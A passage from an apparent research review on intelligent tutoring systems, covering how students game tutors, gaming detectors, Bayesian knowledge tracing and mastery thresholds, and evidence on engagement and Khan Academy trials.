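Designers of the Cognitive Tutor introduced graded hints partly because students had overused a feature that gave the answer on demand. When students learned to click through the hints as well, some designers removed the final hint, and others made students wait between hints.

In 2005, Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn tested a delay, along with advice to ask for hints only when necessary. According to Vanacore and colleagues, students asked for fewer hints but did neither better nor worse overall. Students who knew little at the start may have done slightly better, but the study was too small to be sure. The delay did not end gaming, because students found other ways to do it. It also made hints less useful to students who had been using them properly. Baker and colleagues had warned in 2004 that blocking one form of gaming after another could turn into an arms race,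 at the expense of the majority who do not game.

A patient enough student can guess their way through a lesson without learning it, even when the software sets problems until the student shows mastery and gives credit for a skill only when the first try is right. The software eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move a student on to keep up with the class.

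### Detecting it

A more selective approach is to intervene only with students who are gaming. A *gaming detector* is a program that identifies these students from the record of their clicks. Vanacore and colleagues used one that divides the record into 20-second clips and checks each against 13 patterns, such as a wrong answer followed within five seconds by the same wrong answer in a different box. Other detectors learn from clips that people have labelled.

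Detectors identify far more students as gaming than observers do. In Vanacore and colleagues' data, 94% of students gamed at least once, compared with 24% in the 2004 classrooms. Much of this difference arises because the detector checked about 224 clips of each student, while the observers visited each student about eight times. Students spent a similar share of their time gaming, about 5% in the newer data and 3% in the older. Gaming is therefore better described as something most students do occasionally and a few do often. In the newer data, 9% of students gamed in at least a tenth of their clips.

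Some systems show the results to students and teachers. Two studies found that graphs of students' behaviour reduced gaming, but neither measured whether the students learned more. In 2004 Baker and colleagues suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, which they said would reward students for trying to learn, or at least for getting the software to rate them as trying. Goodhart's law applies to a detector's score too, since students who knew the five-second rule could defeat it by waiting six seconds.

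### Sending students back to what they skipped

Baker and another team tried a different response in 2006. When their detector found that a student had gamed past some material, the tutor gave the student extra exercises on that material. An animated dog also looked pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed.

Students gamed less with this version, and those who gamed learned more with it, according to the 2008 article. The trial covered only about a week of lessons, though, and the result doesn't mean the class as a whole learned more. The exercises have an advantage over a warning because students still have to practise the skill, even if their urge to game is as strong as before. But the experiment can't show how much the exercises contributed, because students also got the dog.

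Schools never used this approach on a large scale. In *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, Li, Zou and colleagues suggest that it may have interrupted lessons too much, or that nobody wanted to write extra exercises for a whole year of material.

### Redesigning the lessons

Li and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the Kupei learning system, tried to discourage gaming without detecting it. Kupei is for students in grades 4 to 9 at after-school centres in China, and its users had found two ways to game it. Some entered random answers until the questions started to repeat, then used answers they remembered or looked up in their problem history. Others opened a practice set to see the questions, quit to find the answers elsewhere, and came back within ten minutes to type them in.

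The redesign limited how much students could practise one concept in a day and then made them wait 36 hours. It also warned them before their last chance of the day and required those who had rushed and failed to watch a video or read notes. The researchers compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it for 343 mathematics students and 345 English students. Gaming fell by about half in mathematics and a quarter in English. Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from students who had been quitting to look up answers. Memorising answers did not fall significantly in either subject.

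The evidence on learning is weaker. In mathematics, accuracy on the first practice set rose from 60% to 66%. This is mildly encouraging because students were looking up fewer answers, which should have lowered their accuracy. But these scores come from inside Kupei, and the students took no outside test. There was also no comparison group, so easier topics or a change in the school calendar could explain some of the rise. Students who had never gamed the system also slowed down on later practice sets, which may mean they were being more careful or the warning worried them.

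Khanna and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment in which about 8,000 students got either the original word problems from a seventh-grade lesson or versions that Carnegie Learning had rewritten to be easier to read. The weakest readers benefited most, mastering the material at a 13% higher rate in 30% less time, according to the tutor's own measures. Gaming fell only among the better readers, so the clearer text seems to have helped the weaker readers in some way other than by reducing gaming, perhaps by letting them understand the questions.

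### Games and delayed hints

A game might make hard problems less frustrating and so give students less reason to game the system. In an earlier study, students who practised decimals in a game called Decimal Point gamed the system less and learned more than students who used an ordinary version, and the reduction in gaming statistically accounted for all of the extra learning. Vanacore and colleagues examined two other games and a version of ASSISTments that held back all hints and feedback until the end of each problem set.

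Their data came from a randomised trial with 1,976 seventh-graders at ten schools. Each student used their assigned program for nine half-hour sessions. The comparison group used ordinary ASSISTments, with immediate hints and feedback. In *From Here to There!*, students drag symbols around to turn one expression into another. In *DragonBox*, they free a dragon from its box by isolating it on one side of an equation. Numbers and algebraic symbols appear gradually.

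The difficulty was to work out which students in the other groups *would* have gamed ordinary ASSISTments, since they never had the chance. The researchers modelled how gaming in the comparison group related to earlier test scores and other information from before the trial. They then used the model to estimate each remaining student's propensity to game, α, where an average student has α = 0 and only about 5% of students are above 1. The effect of a program on a student's algebra score is then

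effect = β₁ + β₃α

where β₁ is the effect on an average student and β₃ is how much it changes as the propensity to game rises. For delayed hints the estimates were −0.10 and +0.10. The table gives the effects in SD, compared with immediate hints.

| Program | Average student (α = 0) | Student very prone to gaming (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints and feedback after the problem set | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| *From Here to There!* | +0.01 | −0.07 |
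| *DragonBox* | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Delaying hints probably harmed the average student and may have helped only the roughly 5% with the strongest tendency to game. Even for them the evidence is not firm, because the estimated probability that β₃ is above zero was 90%. *DragonBox* probably helped students in general, with little sign that it helped gaming students more than others. *From Here to There!* seems to have been worse than ordinary ASSISTments for students prone to gaming. The researchers suggest that its goals were too abstract, which fits the earlier finding about abstract lessons.

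These are all effects on learning. The study did not measure gaming in the three alternative programs, so it can't show whether students learned more because they gamed less or for another reason. None of the programs came close to making up for the lower scores of students who were prone to gaming. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate help only while a student is gaming, so other students would still get it, but they did not test this.

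### Asking a chatbot for the answer

A student using a language-model tutor doesn't need to click through hints or guess, because they can ask for the answer, as the Turkish students often did with GPT Base. This is hardly gaming with a general-purpose chatbot, which is meant to answer questions. It is closer to gaming when the designers have told the tutor to withhold answers, though students can sometimes get them anyway by pressing the tutor.

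General models rarely withhold explanations or answers. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course on AI, using a five-level scale of how directly each reply helped with the task. More than 95% of the replies either explained the task or solved it. Many of these students may have wanted an explanation, so the figure doesn't show how many were trying to avoid work.

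Detectors built for older tutors would be of limited use in conversational tutors. They rely on quick hint requests and strings of similar wrong answers, and a conversation may contain neither. Somebody has to judge from the wording whether a student wants to understand a step or just copy it, and a question like "How do you do this one?" could mean either.

Lee and Park also checked whether the level of help predicted students' results on three later exams. It added little to predictions based on students' earlier achievement and their behaviour in the conversations. But almost every reply fell into the same two categories, so the level of help varied little and any effect on exam results would have been hard to detect. Finding out whether these students would have learned more from a tutor that gave less help would take an experiment that assigned some of them to such a tutor.

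## Mastery estimates

Students can complete problems without learning from them, so the Cognitive Tutor decides when to move them on based on its estimate of how well they have mastered each skill. This follows *mastery learning*, the principle Benjamin Bloom set out in 1968 that students should leave a topic only after showing that they have mastered it.

The mastery estimate is a better proxy for learning than completion because it falls when a student makes mistakes. But it comes from a simple model of how people learn, so it can be wrong if the model's parameters are wrong or if students don't learn the way the model describes.

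### From answers to a probability

The usual method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced. It treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows the skill or doesn't. Four numbers describe a skill:

- L₀ (initial knowledge) is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first question.
- T (learning) is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one question.
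- G (guess) is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- S (slip) is the probability that a student who knows the skill gets the answer wrong.

Developers estimate these from the answers of earlier students. For a new student, the program starts with an estimate L equal to L₀ and revises it after every answer. It first applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

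after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the question:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The program keeps setting questions on the skill until L passes a threshold, usually 0.95.

Suppose L₀ is 0.3, T is 0.1, G is 0.2 and S is 0.1. Out of 100 students, 30 know the skill at the start and 27 of them get the first question right. Of the 70 who don't know it, 14 guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 right answers come from students who know the skill, which makes L′ 0.66. Each of the other 14 students has a one-in-ten chance of having just learned it, which raises the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98, so the student passes. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.63, and the student would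 have needed two more right answers to pass.

Now suppose that each question has only two possible answers, so the true guess rate is 0.5. The same answers are much weaker evidence:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

If the developers had set the guess rate at 0.2, the program would still estimate mastery at 0.98 after three right answers, but nearly one in five of the students it passed would not know the skill. With the correct guess rate, a student would need six right answers in a row to pass.

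### What the threshold rewards

A tutor that sets questions until the estimate passes 0.95 behaves as if it earned one point for each skill whose estimate is above 0.95. Its designers want it to earn one point for each skill the student has learned. The tutor can't observe which skills those are, but it can use the same model to calculate the expected number learned. The best teaching under these two rewards can differ even when all four of the model's parameters are correct.

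For example, suppose a lesson has time for one more question. The student has answered two questions correctly on one skill, so its estimate is 0.92, and hasn't started a second, whose estimate is 0.30. Both skills have the parameters given above.

A question on the first skill has an 84% chance of a right answer, which would take the estimate past the threshold, so it earns 0.84 points on average. A question on the second skill can't take its estimate past 0.95, so it earns nothing. Rewarding the tutor for passing the threshold therefore favours the first skill. But the student probably knows that skill already, so the chance that another question teaches it is only 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.8%. For the second skill the chance is 0.70 × 0.1, or 7%, which is nearly nine times as high, so a reward for learning would favour that skill instead.

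With unlimited time, the student would practise both skills and the conflict would mostly disappear. The extra question on the first skill also has some value, since a teacher may want to be sure the student has learned it before building on it. The threshold becomes a worse guide when someone selects a teaching policy for reaching it quickly. If the program assumes a guess rate of 0.2 for every question, the questions that are easiest to guess will raise the estimate fastest. A policy trained to reach the threshold in fewer steps could favour those questions, even though they give the least evidence of what the student knows.

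### Three explanations of one learning curve

Developers have to infer from students' answers how many students knew a skill beforehand and how often students guess. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) showed that very different values of the two can fit the same learning curve. Its three examples all have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05.

| Students who know the skill at the start | Guess rate | Right answers on the first question |
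|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0 | 53% |
| 36% | 0.30 | 53% |
| 1% | 0.53 | 53% |

The three versions also predict the same percentage of right answers to every later question, but they imply different things about what students know. In the first, more than half of the students arrived with the skill, while in the last almost nobody did and most of the early right answers are guesses. According to Beck and Chang, students would need 24 questions in the first version and 32 in the last to reach a 95% chance of knowing the skill.

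The reason is visible in the formula for the learning curve. After n questions, the model predicts that the share of students who get the next one right will be

(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains that this curve has three free parameters, although the model has four. The guess rate and initial knowledge affect the curve only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), which is about 0.42 in all three examples. A higher guess rate can therefore exactly offset lower initial knowledge.

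Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that the model's parameters can in principle be determined from data. The three examples predict the same class average but make different predictions about individual students. In the version with no guessing, a student who gets the first question right must know the skill and has a 95% chance of getting the second right, compared with only 58% in the version with a guess rate of 0.53. Developers with enough complete records of students' answers can therefore distinguish the three versions, as long as the model describes student learning well.

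### A skill once learned

The standard model does not include forgetting. An estimate falls only after a wrong answer, so a student who passes a skill in September and never practises it again still has the same estimate in May. Atkinson's 1972 vocabulary model did include it. Each word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a temporarily learned word could become unlearned again.

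Because Bayesian knowledge tracing leaves out forgetting, it also counts three right answers in five minutes the same as three over three weeks. A tutor using it would therefore probably have been quicker to pass Rohrer and Taylor's students who practised one solid at a time, even though they did worse on the later test.

### Too much practice for some, too little for others

A tutor *over-practises* a student if it keeps setting questions on a skill the student already knows, and *under-practises* the student if it moves on too early. Raising the threshold reduces under-practice but increases over-practice. Corbett and Anderson found both problems when they introduced the method. Stronger students got more practice than they needed and did better on the test than the model predicted. Weaker students got more practice than the stronger ones, but still too little, and did worse than predicted.

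Some over-practice may be useful. Beck and Rodrigo counted how much over-practice students did in a Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots, and were surprised by how few students were still working towards mastery by the ninth question. But they call it debatable whether all the extra practice was wasted, or whether the tutor could have prevented it. A problem in such a lesson usually exercises several skills, so a student who needs practice on one has to repeat the others. Repeating a skill some days later may also help students remember it, although the model does not account for this.

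Under-practice is more serious, particularly if it falls mainly on students who are already behind. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students to measure how unevenly it could affect slow and fast learners. None knew the skill at the start. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning it from each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. Both groups had guess and slip rates of 20%. The researchers fitted a single model to a mixture of the two groups, which produced a learning rate of about 10%, and then used the model to decide when 5,000 students of each kind should move on. They also tested other rules, including simply requiring several right answers in a row.

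| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who passed without learning | Fast learners who passed without learning | Extra questions, slow learners | Extra questions, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

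"Extra questions" is the average number of questions students answered after they had learned the skill. With one model for everyone, slow learners were about 18 times as likely as fast learners to pass without learning. The model overestimated how quickly the slow group learned, so it too often counted their lucky guesses as knowledge. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the problem, because 2.9% of all students passed without learning, well below the 5% that the threshold is supposed to allow.

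Giving each group its own model nearly closed the gap, but only because the simulated students learned in the all-or-nothing way that the model assumes. In a second simulation, students improved gradually with practice. When the single model rated them as having mastered the skill, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate models gave 45% and 56%, so the gap stayed the same. Bayesian knowledge tracing cannot represent a half-learned skill, so it fits the data with a slip rate above 0.4, as if students knew the skill but kept making careless mistakes. As a result, it rates students as having mastered the skill when they are right only about half the time.

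Doroudi and Brunskill also tried a model in which students improve gradually. It brought both groups of gradual learners to about 96% accuracy, but it gave the slow all-or-nothing learners an average of 19 extra questions.

The size of these gaps depends on the learning rates the researchers chose, but real students show a similar pattern. Corbett and Anderson then adjusted the model's parameters to each student's error rate, which improved their predictions of test scores. In later experiments, however, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered the material. Khan Academy once required ten right answers in a row, and the students who took longest to do this were still more likely to get the next question wrong.

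Still, the single model was far better than giving every student the same number of questions. Doroudi and Brunskill calculate that, with a fixed amount of practice, each student would have to answer about 46 extra questions to make the gap between slow and fast learners equally small.

### Students who never reach mastery

Some students answer question after question without reaching the threshold. Beck and Gong (2013), in *Wheel-Spinning*, compared them to a car spinning its wheels in snow. They counted a student as *wheel-spinning* on a skill after ten questions without mastery, which they defined as three right answers in a row. They found wheel-spinning in 31% of student-skill pairs in the Cognitive Tutor's algebra course and 38% in ASSISTments. A student-skill pair is one student's work on one skill, so these figures don't mean that a third of students were stuck on every skill.

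The definition also includes some students who are doing reasonably well. A student with a steady 70% chance of getting each question right has about a one-in-seven chance of going ten questions without three right answers in a row. But such students are unlikely to account for most of the cases, and allowing more time doesn't solve the problem. In the scatterplot lesson, Beck and Rodrigo found that only 63% of students who attempted at least three problems had mastered the skill by the 15th problem.

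Bayesian knowledge tracing is poorly suited to these students because it gives every question the same chance of teaching them the skill. With a learning rate of 0.1, only 12% of students who start without the skill should still lack it after 20 questions. A student who is still getting most answers wrong by then probably isn't learning from this kind of practice. They may need to go back to an earlier topic or talk to a teacher, but a tutor that only follows the rule "practise until 0.95" will keep setting questions.

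Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, looked for causes of wheel-spinning among 116 students in the Philippines who used the scatterplot lesson. Their analysis pointed to confusion, not boredom. Wheel-spinning students also gamed the system more, and the analysis suggested that wheel-spinning led to the gaming. If so, some students click through hints because the mastery rule keeps giving them problems they can't solve. The animated dog that had reduced gaming in an earlier trial made no difference to wheel-spinning, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers inferred cause and effect from observational data, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that let some students skip the problems they were stuck on.

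*The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) explains that the Cognitive Tutor automatically moves students on when they have tried many problems in a section without mastering it. This ends the wheel-spinning, but they then start the next section without skills it may require.

### Predicting answers and choosing lessons

Researchers often judge a student model by how well it predicts whether a student's next answer will be right. This measure is convenient because the tutor records the answer, but it is also a proxy. A model can predict answers well and still be a bad basis for deciding when a student should stop practising.

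Beck and Chang studied Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which uses speech recognition to listen to children read aloud. They had records of 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, reading 1.95 million words, and treated each of 3,532 different words as a skill. They fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing in the ordinary way and again with *priors*, starting assumptions that steer the parameters towards plausible values.

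The two versions were almost equally good at predicting which words new children would read correctly. They scored 0.614 and 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But they disagreed wildly about how much practice a child would need:

| Word | Practice needed, ordinary fit | Practice needed, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| bought | 302 | 24 |
| Rome | 5,306 | 16 |
| twist | 22,313 | 15 |

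A tutor that used the ordinary fit to decide when to move on would have kept a child reading "twist" for years. About a quarter of all the words had learning rates as low as those of these three words. The version with priors is obviously more sensible, but the two differ so little in predictive accuracy that a developer looking only at that score might have treated them as interchangeable.

Many newer models use neural networks, which learn patterns from students' records. Deep Knowledge Tracing is a well-known early example. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes these networks as faster and more flexible than existing versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing, but impossible to interpret. It adapts some of their techniques to Bayesian knowledge tracing, including ways to account for differences in problem difficulty and student ability, and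 reports a large improvement in performance. In the early 2020s, most commercial tutors still used Bayesian knowledge tracing or simpler rules, such as requiring three right answers in a row.

More accurate predictions from neural networks or language models can reduce some of the errors described above, especially if the model distinguishes fast learners from slow ones or allows for forgetting. A language model can also read a student's explanation, which may reveal that a right answer was a guess. But someone still has to decide how high the predicted chance of a right answer must be before practice ends. If even students who know the skill slip a fifth of the time, no student can reach a 95% chance, which is why Doroudi and Brunskill lowered the threshold to 80%.

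The records also come from students whom a tutor taught in a particular way. A network trained on these records may predict very well that a struggling student will get the next problem wrong, but its prediction doesn't show whether that student would learn more from another problem, a worked solution or a lesson on fractions. Researchers still need to try these options with students and test them later without help, even if they use a larger network or a language model.

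### The algebra trial

The best reason to take mastery estimates seriously is that tutors using them have sometimes raised scores on outside tests. In the largest trial, John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned schools in seven American states to use the Cognitive Tutor's first-year algebra course or keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second. The final test was a 32-question multiple-choice algebra exam from an outside publisher, so students could not pass it by meeting the software's criteria.

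The high-school results, from the What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a US Department of Education review of the research, differ sharply between the two years:

| Year | Students | Effect on algebra score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,328 | −0.06 SD | 0.46 |
| Second | 5,738 | +0.21 SD | 0.04 |

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* reports a similar effect in middle schools in the second year, but with fewer students it was not statistically significant. The second-year high-school result also falls short of significance by the What Works Clearinghouse's standard. The Clearinghouse required a p-value below 0.025 because the researchers had tested two groups of students and so had two chances to find an effect.

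In smaller studies of the algebra course, results ranged from a loss of 0.23 SD to a gain of 0.49 SD. The average across all five algebra studies in the review, including Pane's, is a gain of 0.11 SD. A geometry version lowered scores by 0.19 SD in a trial in Baltimore County. These results suggest that the algebra course can help, probably modestly, but that using mastery estimates does not guarantee a benefit.

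Even the gain in the second year may have had little to do with mastery. Schools received a whole course, which included textbooks, teacher training, and three days of classroom lessons and two days of software each week. Pane and colleagues had expected better results in the second year because teachers would have more experience. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's records for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used the course, and found that students followed the mastery rule less closely in the second year. They also spent a median of 24 hours on the software, down from 33 in the first year. The table shows how their work on each section of the course ended.

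| How the section ended | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| The software moved the student on without mastery | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| A teacher moved the student on | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| The student stopped using the software | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The overall change is small, but in Texas the share of sections that students mastered fell from 84% to 59%. In the second year, several schools also asked for customised courses that put topics in a different order. If the course worked because of the standard sequence and the mastery rule, results should have been better in the first year. But two years are too few to show that following the rule less closely helped, since the teachers' experience and the students also changed.

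Sales and Pane (2017) found that students who were likely to master their sections may have benefited less from the course than others did. Those students may have already known much of the algebra and so had less to gain.

Moving an individual student on early, however, probably did some harm. Israni and colleagues compared students whom teachers had moved out of unfinished sections with similar students who had stayed, and estimated that the moves lowered final test scores, though by very different amounts from one classroom to another. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the result held up fairly well when the researchers allowed for unmeasured differences. In the three states with the most such moves, about 40% happened after at least three-quarters of the class had finished the section, so some teachers were probably trying to keep a student from falling too far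 behind the class, which the software's estimate did not take into account.

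## Engagement and time spent

A mastery rule can only help students who do the practice. In the second year of the algebra trial, the median student spent 24 hours on the software, and most school programs get much less use. So companies that make tutors and schools that buy them often try to increase *engagement*, a word people use for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of engagement

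| Meaning | What the software can record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the system | Minutes logged in, problems attempted | Whether the student was working |
| Returning to it | Days or weeks with any use | Whether the student chose to come back or a teacher required it |
| Enjoyment | Ratings, if students give them | The feelings of students who don't answer, or who answer to be polite |
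| Mental effort on the material | Pace, errors, written explanations | The thinking itself |

Software can log time and return visits directly, but it can only infer mental effort. Measuring enjoyment requires asking students or estimating it from how long they choose to stay. The four don't always increase together. A student who is gaming the system spends a lot of time with little effort. The Harvard physics students worked harder in the active class but felt they had learned less.

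Two measures of the same kind of engagement can also rank versions of a game in opposite orders. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) studied Battleship Numberline, an online game in which players blow up targets by estimating positions on a number line. Some players saw a ship and typed the number where it lay, while others read a number and clicked where they thought a hidden submarine was. The submarine players made more estimates (17 on average, against 12), but the ship players stayed longer (73 seconds against 60) because typing is slower than clicking.

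### The case for engagement

The argument for pursuing engagement is that students learn nothing from a tutor they don't use. A mediocre program that a student opens every day may well teach more than an excellent one abandoned after a week. Engagement matters most for people learning on their own, who have no timetable or teacher to keep them going.

Duolingo, the language-learning app, has built its business on keeping learners motivated. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in a 2023 TED talk that the hardest thing about learning something by yourself is staying motivated. The app therefore borrows techniques from games and social media, including notifications and *streaks*, which count how many days in a row someone has done a lesson. Von Ahn thinks an educational app can be a little less engaging than social media and still compete with it, because people also want to learn.

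A streak counts the days in a row that a learner returns, and one short lesson a day is enough to keep it going. Duolingo's outcome studies come closer to measuring learning. In a 2021 study by the company's researchers and academic colleagues, Americans who had finished the beginner course in Spanish or French scored about as well in reading and listening as university students at the end of four semesters. That is a good result for those who finish, but people who finish a long course are unusually persistent, so we can infer little from it about what a typical user learns or whether streaks helped.

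An even more basic problem with school software is that few students use it as much as recommended. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt looked at a Khan Academy study covering 99 school districts. Students who used the program for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week gained an extra 0.26 SD in mathematics, but only 4.7% of students used it that much. Holt found that studies of competing products also reported gains for students who followed the recommendations, and that a similarly small share of students did.

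Students often make little use of a tutor even when they are given access and time. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 children in grades 1 to 5. The children were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among those working alone, about 40% in one district and nearly half in the other never used the tutor at all. Average use was two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Those who did use it tended to be better readers already.

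The other children worked in small groups with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. They had only 15 minutes of each session for the software, because conversation took up the rest, yet they used it more and read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other. These percentages are large because the starting point was low. In the first district, the increase was from 0.28 to 0.48 stories a week, and the extra time came to about 22 minutes over the whole program. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

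*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which schools got help protecting practice time, supervising students and matching Khan Academy's content to lessons. Weekly use rose from 7 minutes to 47, and mathematics scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks. This is the strongest evidence for making usage a goal, although the extra practice came with better organisation.

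### Why heavy users score higher

The 0.26 SD in the Khan Academy study comes from comparing students who used the software a lot with students who didn't. The Fordham Institute's *accelerating math achievement through customized practice* describes how such a study works. Random assignment wasn't possible, so the analysts sorted students into four groups by weekly minutes and used statistical controls to make the groups more alike. They could adjust for earlier test scores, but adjusting for students' motivation is much harder.

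An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a program teaches nothing. Of 100 students, 20 are highly motivated and gain 10 points over the year, while the other 80 gain 4. Fifteen of the motivated students use the program for 30 minutes a week, but only four of the others do.

| Group | Motivated students | Other students | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 15 | 4 | 8.7 points |
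| Light users | 5 | 76 | 4.4 points |

The heavy users gain twice as much as the light users, even though the program made no difference to anyone. Earlier test scores would not reveal the problem if both kinds of student started the year with the same scores.

Motivation is only one possible explanation. Holt suggests that some teachers work harder to fit the software into their lessons, and that some children have parents who make them do their homework. In a study of the DreamBox program, differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. The software itself may also suit stronger students better. In one classroom a researcher visited, students avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and deducted points.

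A newer study reduces this problem by measuring use at the classroom level. Taryn Eames, Emma Brunskill and colleagues analysed records of more than 200,000 students whose districts had licensed Khan Academy (Stanford University, 2026). They replaced each student's own minutes with the average for the rest of the class, according to Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. A keen student in a class that rarely uses the software therefore counts as a light user. The researchers also allowed for stable differences between teachers, so the comparison is mainly between the same teacher's classes in different years.

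One study found that a classroom averaging 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD, which is 0.0047 SD per hour. If each hour produced the same gain, a student who practised for 30 minutes a week over a 36-week school year would gain about 0.08 SD. That is less than a third of the 0.26 SD gain among students who used Khan Academy for the recommended time. Some of those students probably practised for more than 30 minutes a week, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the 0.26 SD came from differences between the students.

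The classroom method can't remove all confounding. A teacher who has an unusually good year may both set more practice and teach better in the rest of the lesson, and only an experiment can properly separate the two effects.

### A randomised trial in Tennessee

*One Click Away* reports a trial with students who were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions. In each of the 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the other grades continued their usual remedial work. Random assignment made motivated students about as likely to be in one group as the other.

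Students in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes of practice a week, roughly the recommended amount. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per school year than other students' scores, and by about 0.08 SD more in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a third figure, 0.14 SD, which is an estimate for students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole of the second year. Many others had improved enough to leave, so Oreopoulos and Low divided the effect on all students by the share of time students took part, about 61%. This assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. If they continued to benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

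These gains are modest but credible, and similar to those from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The comparison is also fairly demanding, because control groups in 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software in at least some of their sessions.

The students hardly used Khanmigo. Although 96% of them tried it at some point, the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three. Even in sessions in which students made a mistake, the median student asked for help only 17% of the time. The detailed records cover 563 students in the second year, and Oreopoulos and Low sorted their messages into five kinds:

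| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

A count of messages would treat all of these as equal. A tutor could also raise the count without helping anyone, because asking more questions would produce more one-word answers. But a short answer doesn't prove low effort, since a student may have worked hard to find the number. The table shows only that students rarely put their reasoning into words.

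In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. As the second year went on, students also did more practice without having more conversations with Khanmigo. Chalkbeat reports that Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students. In the same article, Oreopoulos says that keen students can use it as a good tutor but that most students don't use it that way.

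Random assignment shows that the program as a whole worked, but not which part was responsible, because the chosen grades got more Khan Academy practice, exercises matched to their test scores, and Khanmigo all at once. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compared students within those grades. Each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a score 0.015 SD higher. Once they accounted for skills mastered, neither the number of conversations nor the number of minutes predicted anything further. These comparisons have the same weakness as the studies of heavy users, because nobody assigned students to master more skills. They do suggest that recording minutes is a poor substitute for recording what students did in that time.

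Gains per hour of practice also vary a lot between programs. In Tennessee, an hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, with a wide margin of error. In India, the extra 40 minutes a week came to about 21 hours, so a gain of almost half an SD works out at more than 0.02 SD per hour, roughly three times as much. The tests and students were different, so this comparison is rough, but such a large difference would be surprising if minutes alone explained the gains. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe supervision and planning in the Indian program, which suggests that students there may have used their time better.

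A minimum amount of use may still be necessary. Oreopoulos's *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning* describes an earlier experiment with teachers in Arlington, Texas. Elementary-school students gained from Khan Academy practice, while middle-school students gained nothing or did slightly worse. The main difference seemed to be that the middle schools had less time for practice.

### Letting an algorithm choose what holds players

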